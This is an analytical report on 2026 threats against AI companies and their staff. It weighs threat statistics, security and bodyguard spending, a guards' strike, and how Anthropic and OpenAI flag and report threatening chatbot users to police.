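In July 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that violent threats against AI companies were rising. Its reporters had seen records showing that San Francisco police had responded to "several" threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. These records are poor evidence of a rise because no one has published figures from the same files for 2024 or 2025.

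Even an exact count from police files could mislead, because the police only learn about threats that somebody reports. Suppose a company receives 100 threats in 2025 and 100 in 2026. In 2025 staff delete most of them, and the company passes 10 to the police. In 2026, after an attack on a rival's chief executive, it asks staff to forward every threat and passes on 60. Police records show six times as many threats, although the company received the same number. If it had received only 50 threats in 2026 and still reported 60% of them, the police would have recorded 30, three times as many as in 2025, even though the actual number had halved.

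The labs' reporting habits have changed. Boguslaw found that Anthropic had begun routinely reporting threats to police departments across the country. OpenAI typically referred 15 to 30 cases of all kinds to the police each year, according to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, a brief summary of a Journal article. Particle News, another news aggregator, says that OpenAI has since strengthened its referral rules. Police files would therefore probably show more threats in 2026 even if the labs had received no more than before. The files can also understate the number of threats if employees become so used to abuse that they stop reporting it.

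A lab could largely avoid this problem by publishing a yearly count of every threat it received, sorted by seriousness, but none appears to have done so. Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing, which Lin quotes, that public attention had "increased physical and informational security risks". It also said it had experienced threats to employee safety, but gave no dates for them. Companies also have a legal reason to mention every serious risk in such a filing, because investors can sue over one they left out.

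### Liferaft's sevenfold rise

Liferaft, a security intelligence firm, found that digital threats against AI executives and data centres rose sevenfold from late February to May 2026, according to Lin. Lin doesn't give the starting number, so the rise could have been from 3 to 21 or from 3,000 to 21,000. The figure also combines threats to people with threats to buildings, so it could have risen sharply without any increase in threats to executives.

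The dates also affect the result, because the period starts before the firebomb attack of 10 April and ends in its aftermath. People post a lot of violent jokes and fantasies after a famous attack, and many soon lose interest. Comparing May 2025 with May 2026 would have been more informative, and continuing into the autumn would have shown whether the rise lasted.

Fortune's own summary of Lin's article shortened the finding to "Threats against AI executives jumped sevenfold this year", leaving out the data centres and the word "digital".

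Security firms such as Liferaft have a commercial interest in reporting a rise in threats, because worried companies buy more of their services. A firm that can choose its own dates and categories therefore has an incentive to publish the steepest rise it finds. Liferaft's figure may still be right, and a firm that monitors the internet for a living may well notice a real change before anyone else. But outsiders cannot check the figure without the posts and the rules for counting them.

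### Threats over data centres

The best long-running data on online threats concern data centres rather than the labs. *A Year of Monitoring* (2026), by the Soufan Center, a research group that studies political violence, covers posts from July 2025 to July 2026, mainly on X and Reddit. The number of posts about data centres surged in April 2026 and then settled at a higher level than before the surge. Hundreds of posts contained threatening language, a small fraction of the total. Most of the direct threats of violence concerned infrastructure, and relatively few were aimed at individuals. The direct threats came in bursts that died away.

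The centre did not publish monthly numbers of threats, so its data cannot show whether threats grew faster than ordinary complaints. If one post in 1,000 is threatening and the number of posts triples, threats triple too, even though the average critic is no more hostile. The Soufan Center (2026) reported a rise in direct threats against people seen as driving AI forward in an earlier briefing, but did not repeat that claim in July.

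Some official warnings add little new evidence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a police intelligence bulletin in which analysts expressed "medium confidence" in a possible threat to data centres in the region. The newspaper could not verify the bulletin. The analysts had no specific information about plans to attack any site near Philadelphia, and they relied partly on news articles, so the bulletin does not independently confirm earlier reports.

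### Six cases against local officials

The Bridging Divides Initiative, a nonpartisan group at Princeton University, tracks threats and harassment against local officials. By April 2026, it had found at least six cases in the previous year connected to AI policy or data centres, according to *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*, a Washington Post article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

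For this count, the researchers define a threat as one person communicating to another an intention to inflict pain, injury, damage or other hostile action, according to Good Authority. They search tens of thousands of news sources and add cases from partner organisations. There is no published figure for the year before, and the victims were public officials, not people who work for AI companies.

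Six cases are also a small share of the threats that local officials face. Bridging Divides Initiative's *Threats and Harassment Dataset* (2025) recorded about 350 events of all kinds in the first eight months of 2025, so six cases in a whole year would be less than 2% of even that partial total.

The group does not appear to have published a newer count of AI cases. Miami Herald's *Data Center Backlash Turns to Threats and Violence as Anger Spreads* (2026), a reprinted Newsweek article, and Tom's Hardware's *Officials nationwide face death threats and gunfire over AI data center projects* describe death threats reported since then in Saline Township and Marshall, Michigan, and in Salix, Iowa. Three cases in a little over four months is a slightly higher rate than six in a year, but these are only the cases that two articles happened to mention, and the true number is probably higher.

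The Marshall case also shows how hard it is to classify a threat. The council banned new data centres for a year, as their opponents wanted, and ten days later police told its members about a death threat. Nobody has established whether the sender supported or opposed the ban.

Monthly figures from the Princeton dataset can change because the researchers keep finding older cases. They reported that threats of all kinds fell from February to March 2026, but Bridging Divides Initiative's *Threats and Harassment Dataset* (2026) shows that the same update added more than 30 events, only 15 of them from March. The count for the latest month will often be too low until later updates add the missing cases. Annual totals are more reliable. Midthun and Spear (2026), in *Strategies to Protect Local Elected Officials*, report that the Initiative recorded 14% more threats and harassment in 2024 than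 in 2023, and 74% more than in 2022. Local officials were therefore facing growing hostility well before the recent anger over data centres.

Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies extremism at the Royal Military College of Canada, told Newsweek that violence is shifting from executives to local officials as executives get guards. This is plausible, since a councillor's home address is usually public. Confirming it would require evidence that threats to executives levelled off or fell as threats to officials rose, but there is no good count of threats to executives.

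### Surveys on tolerance of violence

The same Washington Post article said that Robert Pape, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, had tracked a growing number of Americans who tolerate violence against public officials or corporations. His research group's most relevant published survey is Chicago Project on Security and Threats' *Understanding Support for Political Violence in America Survey May 2025* (2025), which had no question about AI. Respondents said how far they agreed with statements about the use of force:

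| Dates | Adults surveyed | Statement | Agreed or strongly agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–16 September 2024 | 2,214 | "The use of force is justified to prevent Donald Trump from becoming president." | 8.2% |
| 1–5 May 2025 | 2,131 | "The use of force is justified to remove Donald Trump from the presidency." | 21.4% |
| 1–5 May 2025 | 2,131 | "The use of force against Tesla dealerships and cars is justified." | 9.6% |

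The rise from 8.2% to 21.4% may partly reflect a change in the question, from keeping a candidate out of office to removing a sitting president. In the later question, "force" could include marshals evicting a president who refused to leave after Congress had removed him.

The Tesla question is the only one about a company. The Chicago Project on Security and Threats appears to have asked it only once, so it cannot show a trend. It also concerns cars and showrooms, not people, and the answers partly reflect party politics. About 16% of Democrats agreed, compared with 6% of Republicans, when Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, was working for the Trump administration. The project does not list a survey report for 2026.

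Other researchers doubt that so many people really support violence. *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025), from Ohio State's IDEA, describes a survey in which Ryan Kennedy used AI to ask people follow-up questions about their answers. Far fewer endorsed violence than in recent polls. Verasight's *Views on political violence* (2026), a poll of 504 adults published in May, used a more concrete question, and only about 7% said it was acceptable to physically assault someone in support of a cause they agreed with.

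Even a perfect survey of attitudes would provide little information about threats to AI labs. Seven per cent of American adults is more than 18 million people, while there are about eight published cases involving OpenAI and Anthropic over two years. A national poll could not detect an increase of ten dangerous people, which would matter a great deal to the labs' security staff.

### Comparison with other industries

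There appears to be no public count by industry of threats to executives since the killing of UnitedHealthcare's Brian Thompson in December 2024. The closest available source is a monthly list from TorchStone Global (2026), a security firm. The July 2026 list included 51 incidents involving prominent people worldwide, but only four were categorized under business executives.

One of the four involved an AI lab. Activists left body bags outside OpenAI's headquarters to protest its work with the Pentagon, and TorchStone recorded this as harassment. The other three were a bombing in Monaco that critically injured an investor and his wife, a shooting that badly wounded the head of a Russian drone company, and a series of death threats whose targets included Donald Trump Jr.

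One month of cases is far too little to rank industries. TorchStone finds its cases through open-source searches, so it will miss most threats that aren't made public. It also advertises its protection services on the same page. It has issued these lists since May 2023, so a researcher could use them to compare the periods before and after Thompson's death.

AI labs have suffered less physical harm than some other businesses. No lab employee is reported to have been injured in any of the known incidents. In July 2025, by contrast, a gunman killed four people in a Manhattan office tower, apparently while looking for the National Football League's offices. One of them was an executive at Blackstone, an investment firm with which he had no known quarrel. Tesla has suffered more widespread attacks on its property. In March 2025 the FBI said there had been incidents in at least nine states since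 January, including arson and gunfire.

Any rise in threats at the labs is also part of a wider increase in hostility. Princeton SPIA (2026) reported in April that threats against officials spiked in 2025 and that the risk of political violence kept worsening in early 2026. Carnegie Endowment cites state attorneys general, who found that doxxing (publishing someone's private details) and swatting (sending armed police to their home with a hoax call) increased from 2024 to 2025. If threats to AI staff rose about as fast as threats to judges, mayors and other public figures, the cause might have little to do with AI.

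## Guards, bodyguards and office rules

AI labs decide how much protection to buy without a reliable count of the threats against them. Most of what they buy is ordinary for large companies, such as badge readers, guards, drivers and home alarms. They have published little about their security. The best figures come from city records and stock market filings, and some facts about the guards came out during a pay dispute in 2026.

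### Doors, badges and guards

Access control means letting people into a building only if they have a badge or an appointment. It keeps out strangers, but it doesn't stop an employee who turns violent, because his badge works, or people who stay outside, such as the Stop AI members who chained OpenAI's doors.

Office security also relies on employees refusing to hold the door for strangers, which most people are reluctant to do. The man who told a guard at Anthropic in April 2026 that an executive was going to be killed had got into the lobby by walking in close behind an employee who had swiped a badge, according to The Wall Street Journal. The guard rushed to stop him, and the encounter ended without violence or an arrest. A company can install gates that admit one person at a time, but these cause queues every morning.

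Guards are useful mainly because they notice things and talk to people. A guard can recognise a face from a photograph, ask a visitor whom he has come to see, or keep him talking until the police arrive. Guards can do much less against a gunman. California requires 40 hours of training for a guard and at least 664 for a police recruit, and even a trained officer may have no time to react. In the Manhattan office shooting of July 2025, the gunman killed four people, including a guard and a police officer who was working a paid security shift in the building.

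During its lockdown, OpenAI advised employees to hide their badges and branded clothing. This makes them harder to pick out in public and takes almost no effort, but it does little for the many engineers who publish their names and photographs on LinkedIn. Inside the building, employees have to keep their badges visible so that guards can see who is wearing one.

### Homes and travel

Executive protection covers an executive's time away from the office. At home it usually means cameras, alarms, stronger doors and sometimes guards. These give the family some warning and delay an intruder until the police come. Sam Altman already had guards at his home when a man threw a firebomb at the gate on 10 April 2026. They reportedly put out the fire, but they could not easily have stopped someone outside from throwing the firebomb. Cameras may have helped more, since the officers who arrested Daniel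 Moreno-Gama later that morning recognised him.

Executives are at risk when they travel in the open and other people know their schedule. Brian Thompson of UnitedHealthcare was walking to his company's investor conference in 2024, reportedly without a bodyguard, when a gunman killed him. A driver would have shortened the walk and a guard beside him would have watched the street, but they might not have saved him from an attacker who came up from behind.

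Planning can also keep an executive away from trouble. In a 2025 podcast that Boguslaw quotes, an Anthropic security manager described an executive's visit to a major city where protesters had moved their demonstration to an earlier time. The security team learned of the change about an hour ahead and sent the executive by another route. The manager did not suggest that anyone had planned an attack, so the executive may not have been in danger.

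Public appearances are harder to protect because they are meant to be open to strangers. In November 2025, an investigator served a subpoena on Altman at a theatre. Bag searches there would have reduced the chance that the investigator had a gun, but would not have stopped him from approaching Altman.

### Police officers for hire

San Francisco also lets companies hire uniformed, armed police officers under a programme called 10B, after the section of the city code that permits it. The police chief must approve each request. In early 2024 a standard officer cost $135 an hour during the day, and a lieutenant could cost nearly $190 at night.

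WIRED's *Here’s How Much San Francisco Tech Companies Pay for Police Protection* came out within weeks of the attack on Altman's home. It used public records to show what technology companies had paid:

| Company | Period | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | 2024 | About $727,907 | Regular cover at its offices, through a security firm |
| Salesforce | 2024 | Nearly $41,000 | A conference |
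| Airbnb | 2024 | About $428,443 | Regular cover at its offices |
| Microsoft | 2024 | $1,622.16 | A single bill |
| Zoox | 2024 | $838.43 | A large staff gathering |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $813.43 | Unspecified cover at the Asian Art Museum |
| Humane | Late 2023 | More than $27,000 | Officers outside its offices over about three months |
| Twitter (now X) | January to March 2023 | $20,711.48 | Not specified |

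OpenAI's bill would cover about six hours of one officer's time. A police spokesperson told WIRED that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had been a regular customer. Salesforce and Airbnb, which spent far more, have hired officers since at least 2019, so their bills probably have little to do with hostility to AI. At the daytime rate, Airbnb's bill would cover one officer working about 60 hours a week all year. Based on invoices, Mission Local put Salesforce's police bill at about $1 million over 18 months, which is consistent with WIRED's figure for 2024.

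WIRED had complete records only up to 2024, so its figures cannot show whether either lab started hiring officers after the lockdown or the firebomb. The spokesperson's answer suggests that neither lab was regularly hiring them by the spring of 2026.

Hiring police makes most sense when a company is worried about a particular person. Humane, a hardware start-up, asked for officers from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays. In a briefing sheet, the police department told them to look out for someone with previous arrests and a history of harassing Humane's staff and vandalising its buildings. An officer who knows that can act quickly, and the sight of a police car may deter the person. But officers who leave at 6 p.m. offer no protection against an attack before dawn, which is when someone threw the firebomb at Altman's gate.

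Seth Stoughton, who runs a policing programme at the University of South Carolina, told WIRED that there is no research on whether officers do the job better than guards. The police rate is about six times the $22 an hour that the guards' union says its members earn, although security contractors charge companies more than the guard's wage. City officials have also complained that some officers may be abusing sick leave to work these easier shifts for overtime.

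AI labs have another reason to be cautious because protesters gather outside their offices. If OpenAI had been paying an hourly wage to the officers who came to the February 2025 blockade, the protesters would have had good reason to doubt that the officers were neutral, however fairly they behaved.

### What changed after the lockdown and the firebomb

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have publicly described how it changed its physical security after November 2025 or April 2026. OpenAI's advice on badges and logos applied to one afternoon, and there is no later report that it became a permanent rule. When WIRED asked about hired police, Anthropic declined to comment and OpenAI did not respond. Their silence is sensible, since details about the guards could help the next attacker, but without them outsiders cannot tell how much either company did.

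In July 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that technology executives at companies large and small were reconsidering their personal security and how they talked about their products to a wary public. The Information reported that business was booming for security firms after the attack on Altman, and that wealthy clients wanted bodyguards who were smarter and better company than traditional ones.

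The Information's first example is weaker evidence of a change since April. An unnamed technology founder said he had seen Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, with at least five guards in Manhattan in 2025, before the attack. The founder had also noticed more security around the heads of Databricks and Shopify at industry events, and wondered whether he should get more himself. None of the three companies is a leading AI lab, and all three declined to comment.

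### Why bodyguards count as pay

Companies listed on US stock exchanges must publish what they pay their top executives. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets, counts a benefit as pay if it has a personal aspect, even when the company has a good business reason to provide it. A guard at the chief executive's house or on a family holiday is therefore a perquisite, unlike a guard in the office lobby, who is an ordinary business expense. The company has to include the cost of the perquisite in the pay table under "all other compensation".

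This rule is the reason that anyone outside the companies knows the sums. The proxy statements that large companies sent to shareholders in 2025 cover roughly the calendar year 2024, so they show what protection cost before the OpenAI lockdown and the firebomb:

- **Meta** reported about $27 million of other compensation for Mark Zuckerberg. Most of it was for security, including a fixed allowance of $14 million for him and his family.
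- **Alphabet**, which owns Google DeepMind, spent about $8.3 million on security for Sundar Pichai, up from about $6.8 million in 2023.
- **Nvidia** spent about $3.5 million on security and a driver for Huang in the financial year that ended in January 2025.

Anthropic had no such duty until it prepared to go public. Lin, whose article quotes the company's filing for its stock market listing, reported that Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei in 2025. In the filing, Anthropic also warned investors in general terms about threats to employees' safety. OpenAI does not appear to have published a figure for Altman.

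Amodei's security budget is large for one person, but it would have covered little more than two guard posts staffed day and night, with not much left for cars, alarms or travel. At the $135 an hour that San Francisco charged for a police officer in early 2024, each post would cost nearly $1.2 million a year. The budget predates the attack on Altman's home, so it doesn't reflect any response by Anthropic to that attack.

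Boards usually justify this spending by saying that the danger comes with the job. Meta's board has argued that people angry at the company direct their anger at Zuckerberg because they identify him so closely with it. The board does not consider his security a personal perk, although SEC rules require the company to report the cost as one. Boards also commission security studies from outside firms. A study gives directors some evidence for their decision, and under US tax rules it can let the executive avoid income tax on some of the protection, such as a secure car.

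The boards have a good point, since Moreno-Gama allegedly targeted Altman because of OpenAI's work, and losing a chief executive could cost a lab far more than a few million dollars. But shareholders cannot easily separate safety from comfort, because a car with a driver is both safer and more pleasant than a taxi. A board also cannot prove its case by publishing every threat, since that could frighten the executive's family and encourage imitators. A fixed allowance is especially hard to judge because it stays the same whether threats rise or fall.

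### Who gets less protection

The pay tables cover only a handful of executives at each company, so they don't show what a lab pays for cameras at the home of an engineer who has received a threat. The public can find out what Anthropic spent on Amodei's security but not whether it spent anything to protect the homes of its other staff.

No company could protect every employee the way it protects its chief executive. A round-the-clock guard for each of 1,000 employees would cost over $1 billion a year at the police rate. Much cheaper measures would help the few who need them. A lab can give staff a number to call at night, help them remove their home addresses from websites that sell personal data, and pay for a hotel after a serious threat.

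Employees' families are the hardest to protect. The Wall Street Journal reported that the job applicant who had used a false name allegedly posted a threat to skin the children of Anthropic employees. Office guards cannot do anything about that, and the company has no obvious place to send other guards when a public threat is aimed at so many unnamed children. It could warn parents and help them talk to schools.

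Guards sometimes get hurt. KQED's *Northern California Security Officers Campaign for Better Wages, Training* (2026) quoted a guard from San Leandro who said that colleagues had been knocked down and that one had needed 23 stitches after someone slashed their arm. She was speaking about guards in general, and no report describes an injury like that at an AI lab. The same article covered a rally in San Francisco on 16 April 2026, the day after the incident in Anthropic's lobby. David Huerta, the president of the guards' union, said California had more than 330,000 private guards and 90,000 police officers. Guards therefore often have to respond to emergencies first, with far less training than police.

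### The guards' strike

The guards at OpenAI's and Anthropic's offices work for contractors such as Allied Universal, Securitas and GardaWorld, according to The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026). The headline is misleading, because 14,000 is the number of guards the union represents across California, including those at hospitals, film studios and transport hubs. The number who guard AI labs is not public.

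The union, SEIU United Service Workers West, had been negotiating a new contract since April. It wanted a path to a minimum wage of $30 an hour, better health cover and more training. 48 Hills' *Security guards protect billion-dollar tech companies—and can’t get a decent contract* (2026) cited figures from UC Berkeley that put guards' median pay at $20.09 an hour, compared with $28.16 for all workers in California. It also reported that only about half of the state's guards had access to health insurance.

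The contractors first offered a raise of 25 cents an hour over four years, according to the union's account in Stand for Security's *Union security officers rally in downtown San Francisco* (2026). That is about $520 a year for a full-time guard. The contractors later offered more, but the union did not say how much. Jerry Longoria, who works for Allied Universal and has been a guard in the city for more than 20 years, said he rented a single room and shared a bathroom and kitchen with other residents.

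The dispute affected Anthropic before any strike began. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Anthropic Tells Staff to Work From Home* that Allied Universal had warned Anthropic that guards might walk out. Anthropic told its San Francisco staff to stay at home on Monday 24 and Tuesday 25 August. The union said that it had neither authorised nor threatened a strike for that week. Allied Universal may have been overcautious, or it may have heard something from its guards that the union had not.

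Boguslaw wrote that Anthropic sent its advice in response to the strike vote, but the union announced the vote on 2 September, more than a week after the two days at home. He may have meant a second email, though no other report mentions one.

Anthropic was clearly unwilling to open its offices without enough guards. It might have been reacting to the threats of the previous months, or it might equally have done what any company would with nobody to check visitors or help in a fire. Keeping staff at home was easy for Anthropic, which requires most of them to be in the office only a quarter of the time. It also protects them well against an attack on the office, but not against an attacker who knows where they live.

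The union called its action an unfair labour practice strike, which in American law means a strike over something illegal the employer has done. Workers in such a strike have more protection because the employer cannot permanently replace them. A low offer is not illegal in itself. Stand for Security complained of unfair practices on the job but did not say which law the contractors had broken.

On 15 September the guards gave 72 hours' notice of a strike. The Chinese news site ifeng, summarising Business Insider, reported that Allied Universal promised to keep its operations safe and reliable, and that no Bay Area technology company had yet announced office closures. Talks continued without an agreement, and thousands of guards across California stopped work on 18 September. KQED's *Bay Area Security Workers Guarding Big Tech Offices Strike* (2026) described a rally outside Salesforce's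 headquarters, where a union leader said that many service workers contribute to the success of the city's very profitable technology companies.

The labs could afford to help settle the dispute, though the contractors set the wages. Raising guards' pay from $22 to $30 an hour would add about $70,000 a year in wages for each post staffed day and night. The $2.75 million that Anthropic spent guarding Amodei would have covered that raise at 39 posts for a year. Higher pay might also improve security by keeping guards long enough to learn who belongs in the building. Nobody has tested this at the labs, and the most vocal advocates of the argument are the union and the politicians who support it.

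As of 5 December 2026, no outlet appears to have reported a settlement, the length of the strike, or any security incident at an AI lab during it.

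## Tracking suspects and reporting users to the police

Guards can only look out for a particular person if someone has already identified him. At an AI lab, the first warning might come from a receptionist, a police officer, a worried friend or the lab's own chatbot. Anthropic has disclosed more than OpenAI about how it follows up on these warnings, but most of what is public comes from a statement to a newspaper, a job advertisement, a podcast and three cases in which it reported a user.

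### From a worrying message to a police report

In July 2026 Anthropic told The Wall Street Journal that it would "track concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process", according to Boguslaw. The company said this helped it notice early when someone's behaviour was escalating, but it did not describe the steps in the process.

Anthropic's August job advertisement was for an intelligence specialist, on a salary of $180,000 to $230,000, to investigate "specific threats, actors, and events" and write assessments of them. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic To Track Anti-AI Activists Before Crime Using 'Predictive' Surveillance* (2026) reported that the work included behaviour-based threat assessments and open-source intelligence (research using public material such as social media posts).

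Combined with ordinary threat assessment practice, this suggests a process roughly like the following:

1. A guard sees something odd, an employee forwards an email, or software flags a conversation with the chatbot.
2. Someone reads the message or interviews the witness, and discards obvious jokes and mistakes.
3. The security team opens a file, tries to identify the person and looks for earlier contact with the company.
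4. An analyst judges whether the person is preparing for violence, for instance by buying a weapon or learning an executive's movements.
5. The team decides what to do. It could keep watching, give guards a photograph, ban an account, seek a restraining order or call the police.
6. The team looks at the file again when something changes, and ideally closes it if nothing does.

Suppose a man emails a lab in March to complain about a bill. In May he writes to a different department that the staff "will be sorry". In June a guard sees him photographing the staff car park. Each incident involved a different employee, and none of them saw enough to justify calling the police. If the lab keeps all three incidents in one file, staff can see that he may be preparing to act on his threat.

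A file on a suspect can also mislead an analyst. After reading the suspect's emails, the analyst may be too quick to conclude that a similar-looking man in the car park is the person who wrote them, and may then see everything harmless the man does as part of a pattern.

Only part of this process is publicly documented at Anthropic. Public sources do not show how long the company keeps a file, who can read it, or whether the staff who review chats share their findings with the staff who brief the guards.

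OpenAI does not appear to have described a similar process. But it circulated photographs of Sam Kirchner during the November 2025 lockdown, after Stop AI warned about him, so it can assemble information on a person quickly.

### Watching a protest and keeping files on protesters

Anthropic listed activism among the threats that its new specialist would "identify, assess, track, and investigate", alongside terrorism, crime, geopolitical instability and foreign states targeting the AI industry. Boguslaw took this as evidence that the company was building an extensive system to monitor people who oppose the rapid development of AI.

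His other main evidence was the 2025 podcast in which Keon Ellison, an Anthropic security manager, described steering an executive around a protest. The organisers had brought the protest forward because of a problem with permits. Samdesk, a company that sells alerts about unfolding events, gave the security team an hour's warning, and the team took the executive into the hotel through a service entrance.

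To do this, Anthropic needed to know where the protest was and when it would start, but not who was taking part. A film studio might use the same alert to get an actor to a premiere, and would respond in much the same way to a marathon or a burst water main. Ellison said the trip happened the year before the podcast, apparently in 2024, well before the lockdown and the firebomb. His quoted remarks don't indicate that the protest was about AI.

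Keeping files on protesters is far more intrusive. An analyst would record who attended, perhaps with their photographs, employers and friends, and add to each person's file whenever they came back. Someone who had only held a placard could find that a guard knew her name, or that a recruiter had rejected her because of the file. Fear of this might keep her away from the next protest, even if the company never used the information.

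The evidence shows that Anthropic watched a protest and keeps files on some individuals whose behaviour worries it, but not that it keeps files on people merely because they protest. Tech Times UK found no evidence that Anthropic had investigated anyone at the protest Ellison described or had reported them to the police.

The job advertisement still gives protesters reason for concern. "Activism" covers petitions as well as blockades, and an instruction to investigate "actors" could easily lead to files on campaigners. Anthropic did not respond to Boguslaw's request for comment. It could have said that it opens a file on a protester only for conduct that would worry it whoever did it, such as following an employee home. Amazon faced a similar row in 2020 over an advertisement for analysts to monitor threats from labour organising, and withdrew it within a day.

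### The user who said he had a rifle

On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a Claude user wrote that he had bought an AR-15, a semi-automatic rifle, and had Dario Amodei "in his sights". The San Francisco Standard, a local news site, obtained the police report and published the story on 4 September. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* dates the incident to 2025, apparently by mistake. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, by the consultant Brinsa (2026), gives the fullest summary of the Standard's story.

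Anthropic banned the account and told San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. It said the user "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic", according to Common Dreams. The man told the Standard that he was "just fucking around". As of 4 September 2026, he had not been arrested or charged. An Anthropic spokesperson told the Standard that the company's safeguards process had worked as intended.

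The delay of more than three days is hard to reconcile with an emergency. If Anthropic's reviewers believed on Friday that a man with a rifle was about to kill its chief executive, they should have called the police that evening. But they may not have read the messages until Monday or Tuesday, since software could have flagged them over the weekend when nobody was free to look. In that case, Anthropic was slow to notice the threat rather than slow to report it, and that problem is probably easier to fix.

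Anthropic also refused to show the police the messages, citing an internal policy, according to Boguslaw. This made it much harder for officers to judge the threat for themselves. "I've got Dario in my sights" could be part of a detailed plan or a joke, and officers would need to see the surrounding conversation to tell which. The police could have asked a judge for a warrant, but there is no report that they did.

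Anthropic may have had a good reason, because a full chat history can contain medical problems, affairs and legal worries that have nothing to do with a threat, and a company that hands it over on request cannot get it back. In *惊动FBI！韩国男子对AI扬言“炸Anthropic总部”，韩警方上门排查*, Lin and Yang (2026) reported that South Korean experts similarly worry that investigators will search someone's whole chatbot history and present unrelated remarks as signs of a planned crime.

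But Anthropic could have given police just the threatening messages and a few lines on either side. Its summary also protected the user's privacy poorly, because it disclosed the most damaging part of the conversation and left out anything that might have helped him. US law on stored messages treats the substance or meaning of a message as part of its contents, so the summary may have needed the same legal justification as a transcript.

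### The bomb threat from South Korea

On the afternoon of 24 November 2026, a man in his forties in Namyangju, a city near Seoul, lost his temper with Claude. According to *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?* (Kim, 2026), he wrote something to the effect that he would go to Anthropic's headquarters and blow it up, and would send explosives by freight.

Anthropic passed the message and the man's user information to the FBI, and did so immediately, according to Kim. The FBI treated the message as a real threat and asked South Korea's national police for help, according to the Korean business newspaper Edaily. Police used the man's internet address to identify him. At about 11 a.m. on 2 December, officers went to his flat while a tactical unit stood by.

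Police found no explosives. The man said he had disliked the chatbot's answers and had sworn at it as a joke because he was angry. They decided he was not dangerous and left.

AFP called the visit a raid, and Edaily used a similar word in its headline. Kim described it more mildly, saying officers went to the man's home to check whether he was dangerous. None of the three reported that police broke down a door or arrested him.

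The reports also differ on whether the case is over. AFP wrote on 3 December that police had closed it. A day later, Lin and Yang, writing in China's Global Times, cited the Korean broadcaster MBC as saying that police were still considering whether his words were punishable, because he had typed them to an AI and not posted them in a public forum. Both could be right, since the official whom Kim quoted said that officers had closed the matter at the scene, which could mean only that the emergency was over. In 2025 South Korea created an offence of threatening the public, but it requires the threat to be made publicly, and police may have been considering whether his words met that requirement. As of 4 December 2026, police had not opened a formal criminal case against him.

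Almost eight days passed between the message and the visit, long enough for a man who really had explosives to mail them. Most of the delay probably came after Anthropic's report, as the case went through two national police forces. The company could not have sent a guard to Namyangju, so it had no faster way to check on him. But it could have warned the staff who open its mail, and may have done so.

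Anthropic sent the FBI this man's message but had reportedly refused to show San Francisco police the messages about the rifle. The company does not appear to have explained the difference. It may have changed its policy after the criticism in September, or it may have considered the threat to send a bomb an emergency but not considered the earlier threat one by the Tuesday.

### A threat against a sheriff's office

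In the third case, Anthropic was not the target. According to Brinsa, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, told Claude at 5:10 on a Saturday morning that she would shoot up the Lee County Sheriff's Office. Shortly after 1 a.m. the next night, she wrote that she had a new gun. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* that deputies arrested her at home.

The woman's arrest report is the best evidence of how Anthropic finds such messages. Brinsa, relying on other outlets' descriptions of the report, wrote that automated monitoring flagged her messages, human reviewers read them because they were so severe, and the company then told the authorities. According to the sheriff, the woman told investigators that she used Claude as a diary.

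*Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) states that the user was accused of a second-degree felony as of 5 October 2026. She is probably charged under a Florida law against sending a written threat of a shooting in any way that lets another person see it. Her lawyer could argue that a chat is like a diary, which nobody writes for others to read. Prosecutors could answer that Anthropic's staff can read chats and had read hers.

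The rifle case would be harder to prosecute under California's criminal threat law because a man who thinks he is talking only to software may not mean his words as a threat.

Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026) links to a Tom's Hardware article that counted the woman's conversation as at least the third such conversation to reach police since August. Brinsa counted only two from Anthropic by 1 December, before the Korean case became public. The true number of reports is almost certainly higher, because newspapers would never cover most of them.

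### What the companies' rules allow

US law lets a company give the authorities a user's messages without a court order if it believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving danger to a person, as Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology consultancy, explained. The law does not require this, so whether a company reports a user depends largely on its own rules.

Anthropic has several policies on disclosing user information to the authorities, and they do not match. Its help page on government requests for user information includes an exception for emergencies that may cause imminent physical harm or death, and another document, on requests from law enforcement, describes a similar exception. Both mainly cover requests from the authorities, but in all three known cases Anthropic contacted the authorities first.

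Anthropic's privacy policy is broader. The company published a new version on 8 June 2026 that took effect on 8 July, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to such documents. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Anthropic Consumer Privacy Policy Takes Effect July 8* reported that the new version lets Anthropic share conversations with law enforcement on its own initiative if it believes in good faith that it has grounds to.

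In 2025, OpenAI announced its rule for reporting users to the police. Software sends worrying conversations to a small team of trained reviewers, who can ban the user. If the reviewers find "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", the company may tell the police, according to the announcement, which Futurism quoted. OpenAI has reportedly strengthened its referral rules since then.

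| Rule | When the company may disclose | Must the danger be imminent? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's help page | It believes an emergency may lead to physical harm or death | Yes |
| Anthropic's document on law enforcement requests | It believes disclosure is necessary to prevent an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury | Not explicitly |
| Anthropic's earlier privacy policy | It decides that disclosure is necessary to protect anyone's health and safety | No |
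| Anthropic's privacy policy since July 2026 | It believes in good faith that disclosure is reasonably necessary, for example to prevent serious harm to people or property | No |
| OpenAI's 2025 announcement | Reviewers find a threat of serious physical harm to others | Yes |

An older version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* already let the company disclose personal data to protect "the health and safety of you or any other person", though some critics treated the July policy as a new power to inform on users. The July wording is more explicit and adds harm to property, which is relevant to a threat to blow up a building.

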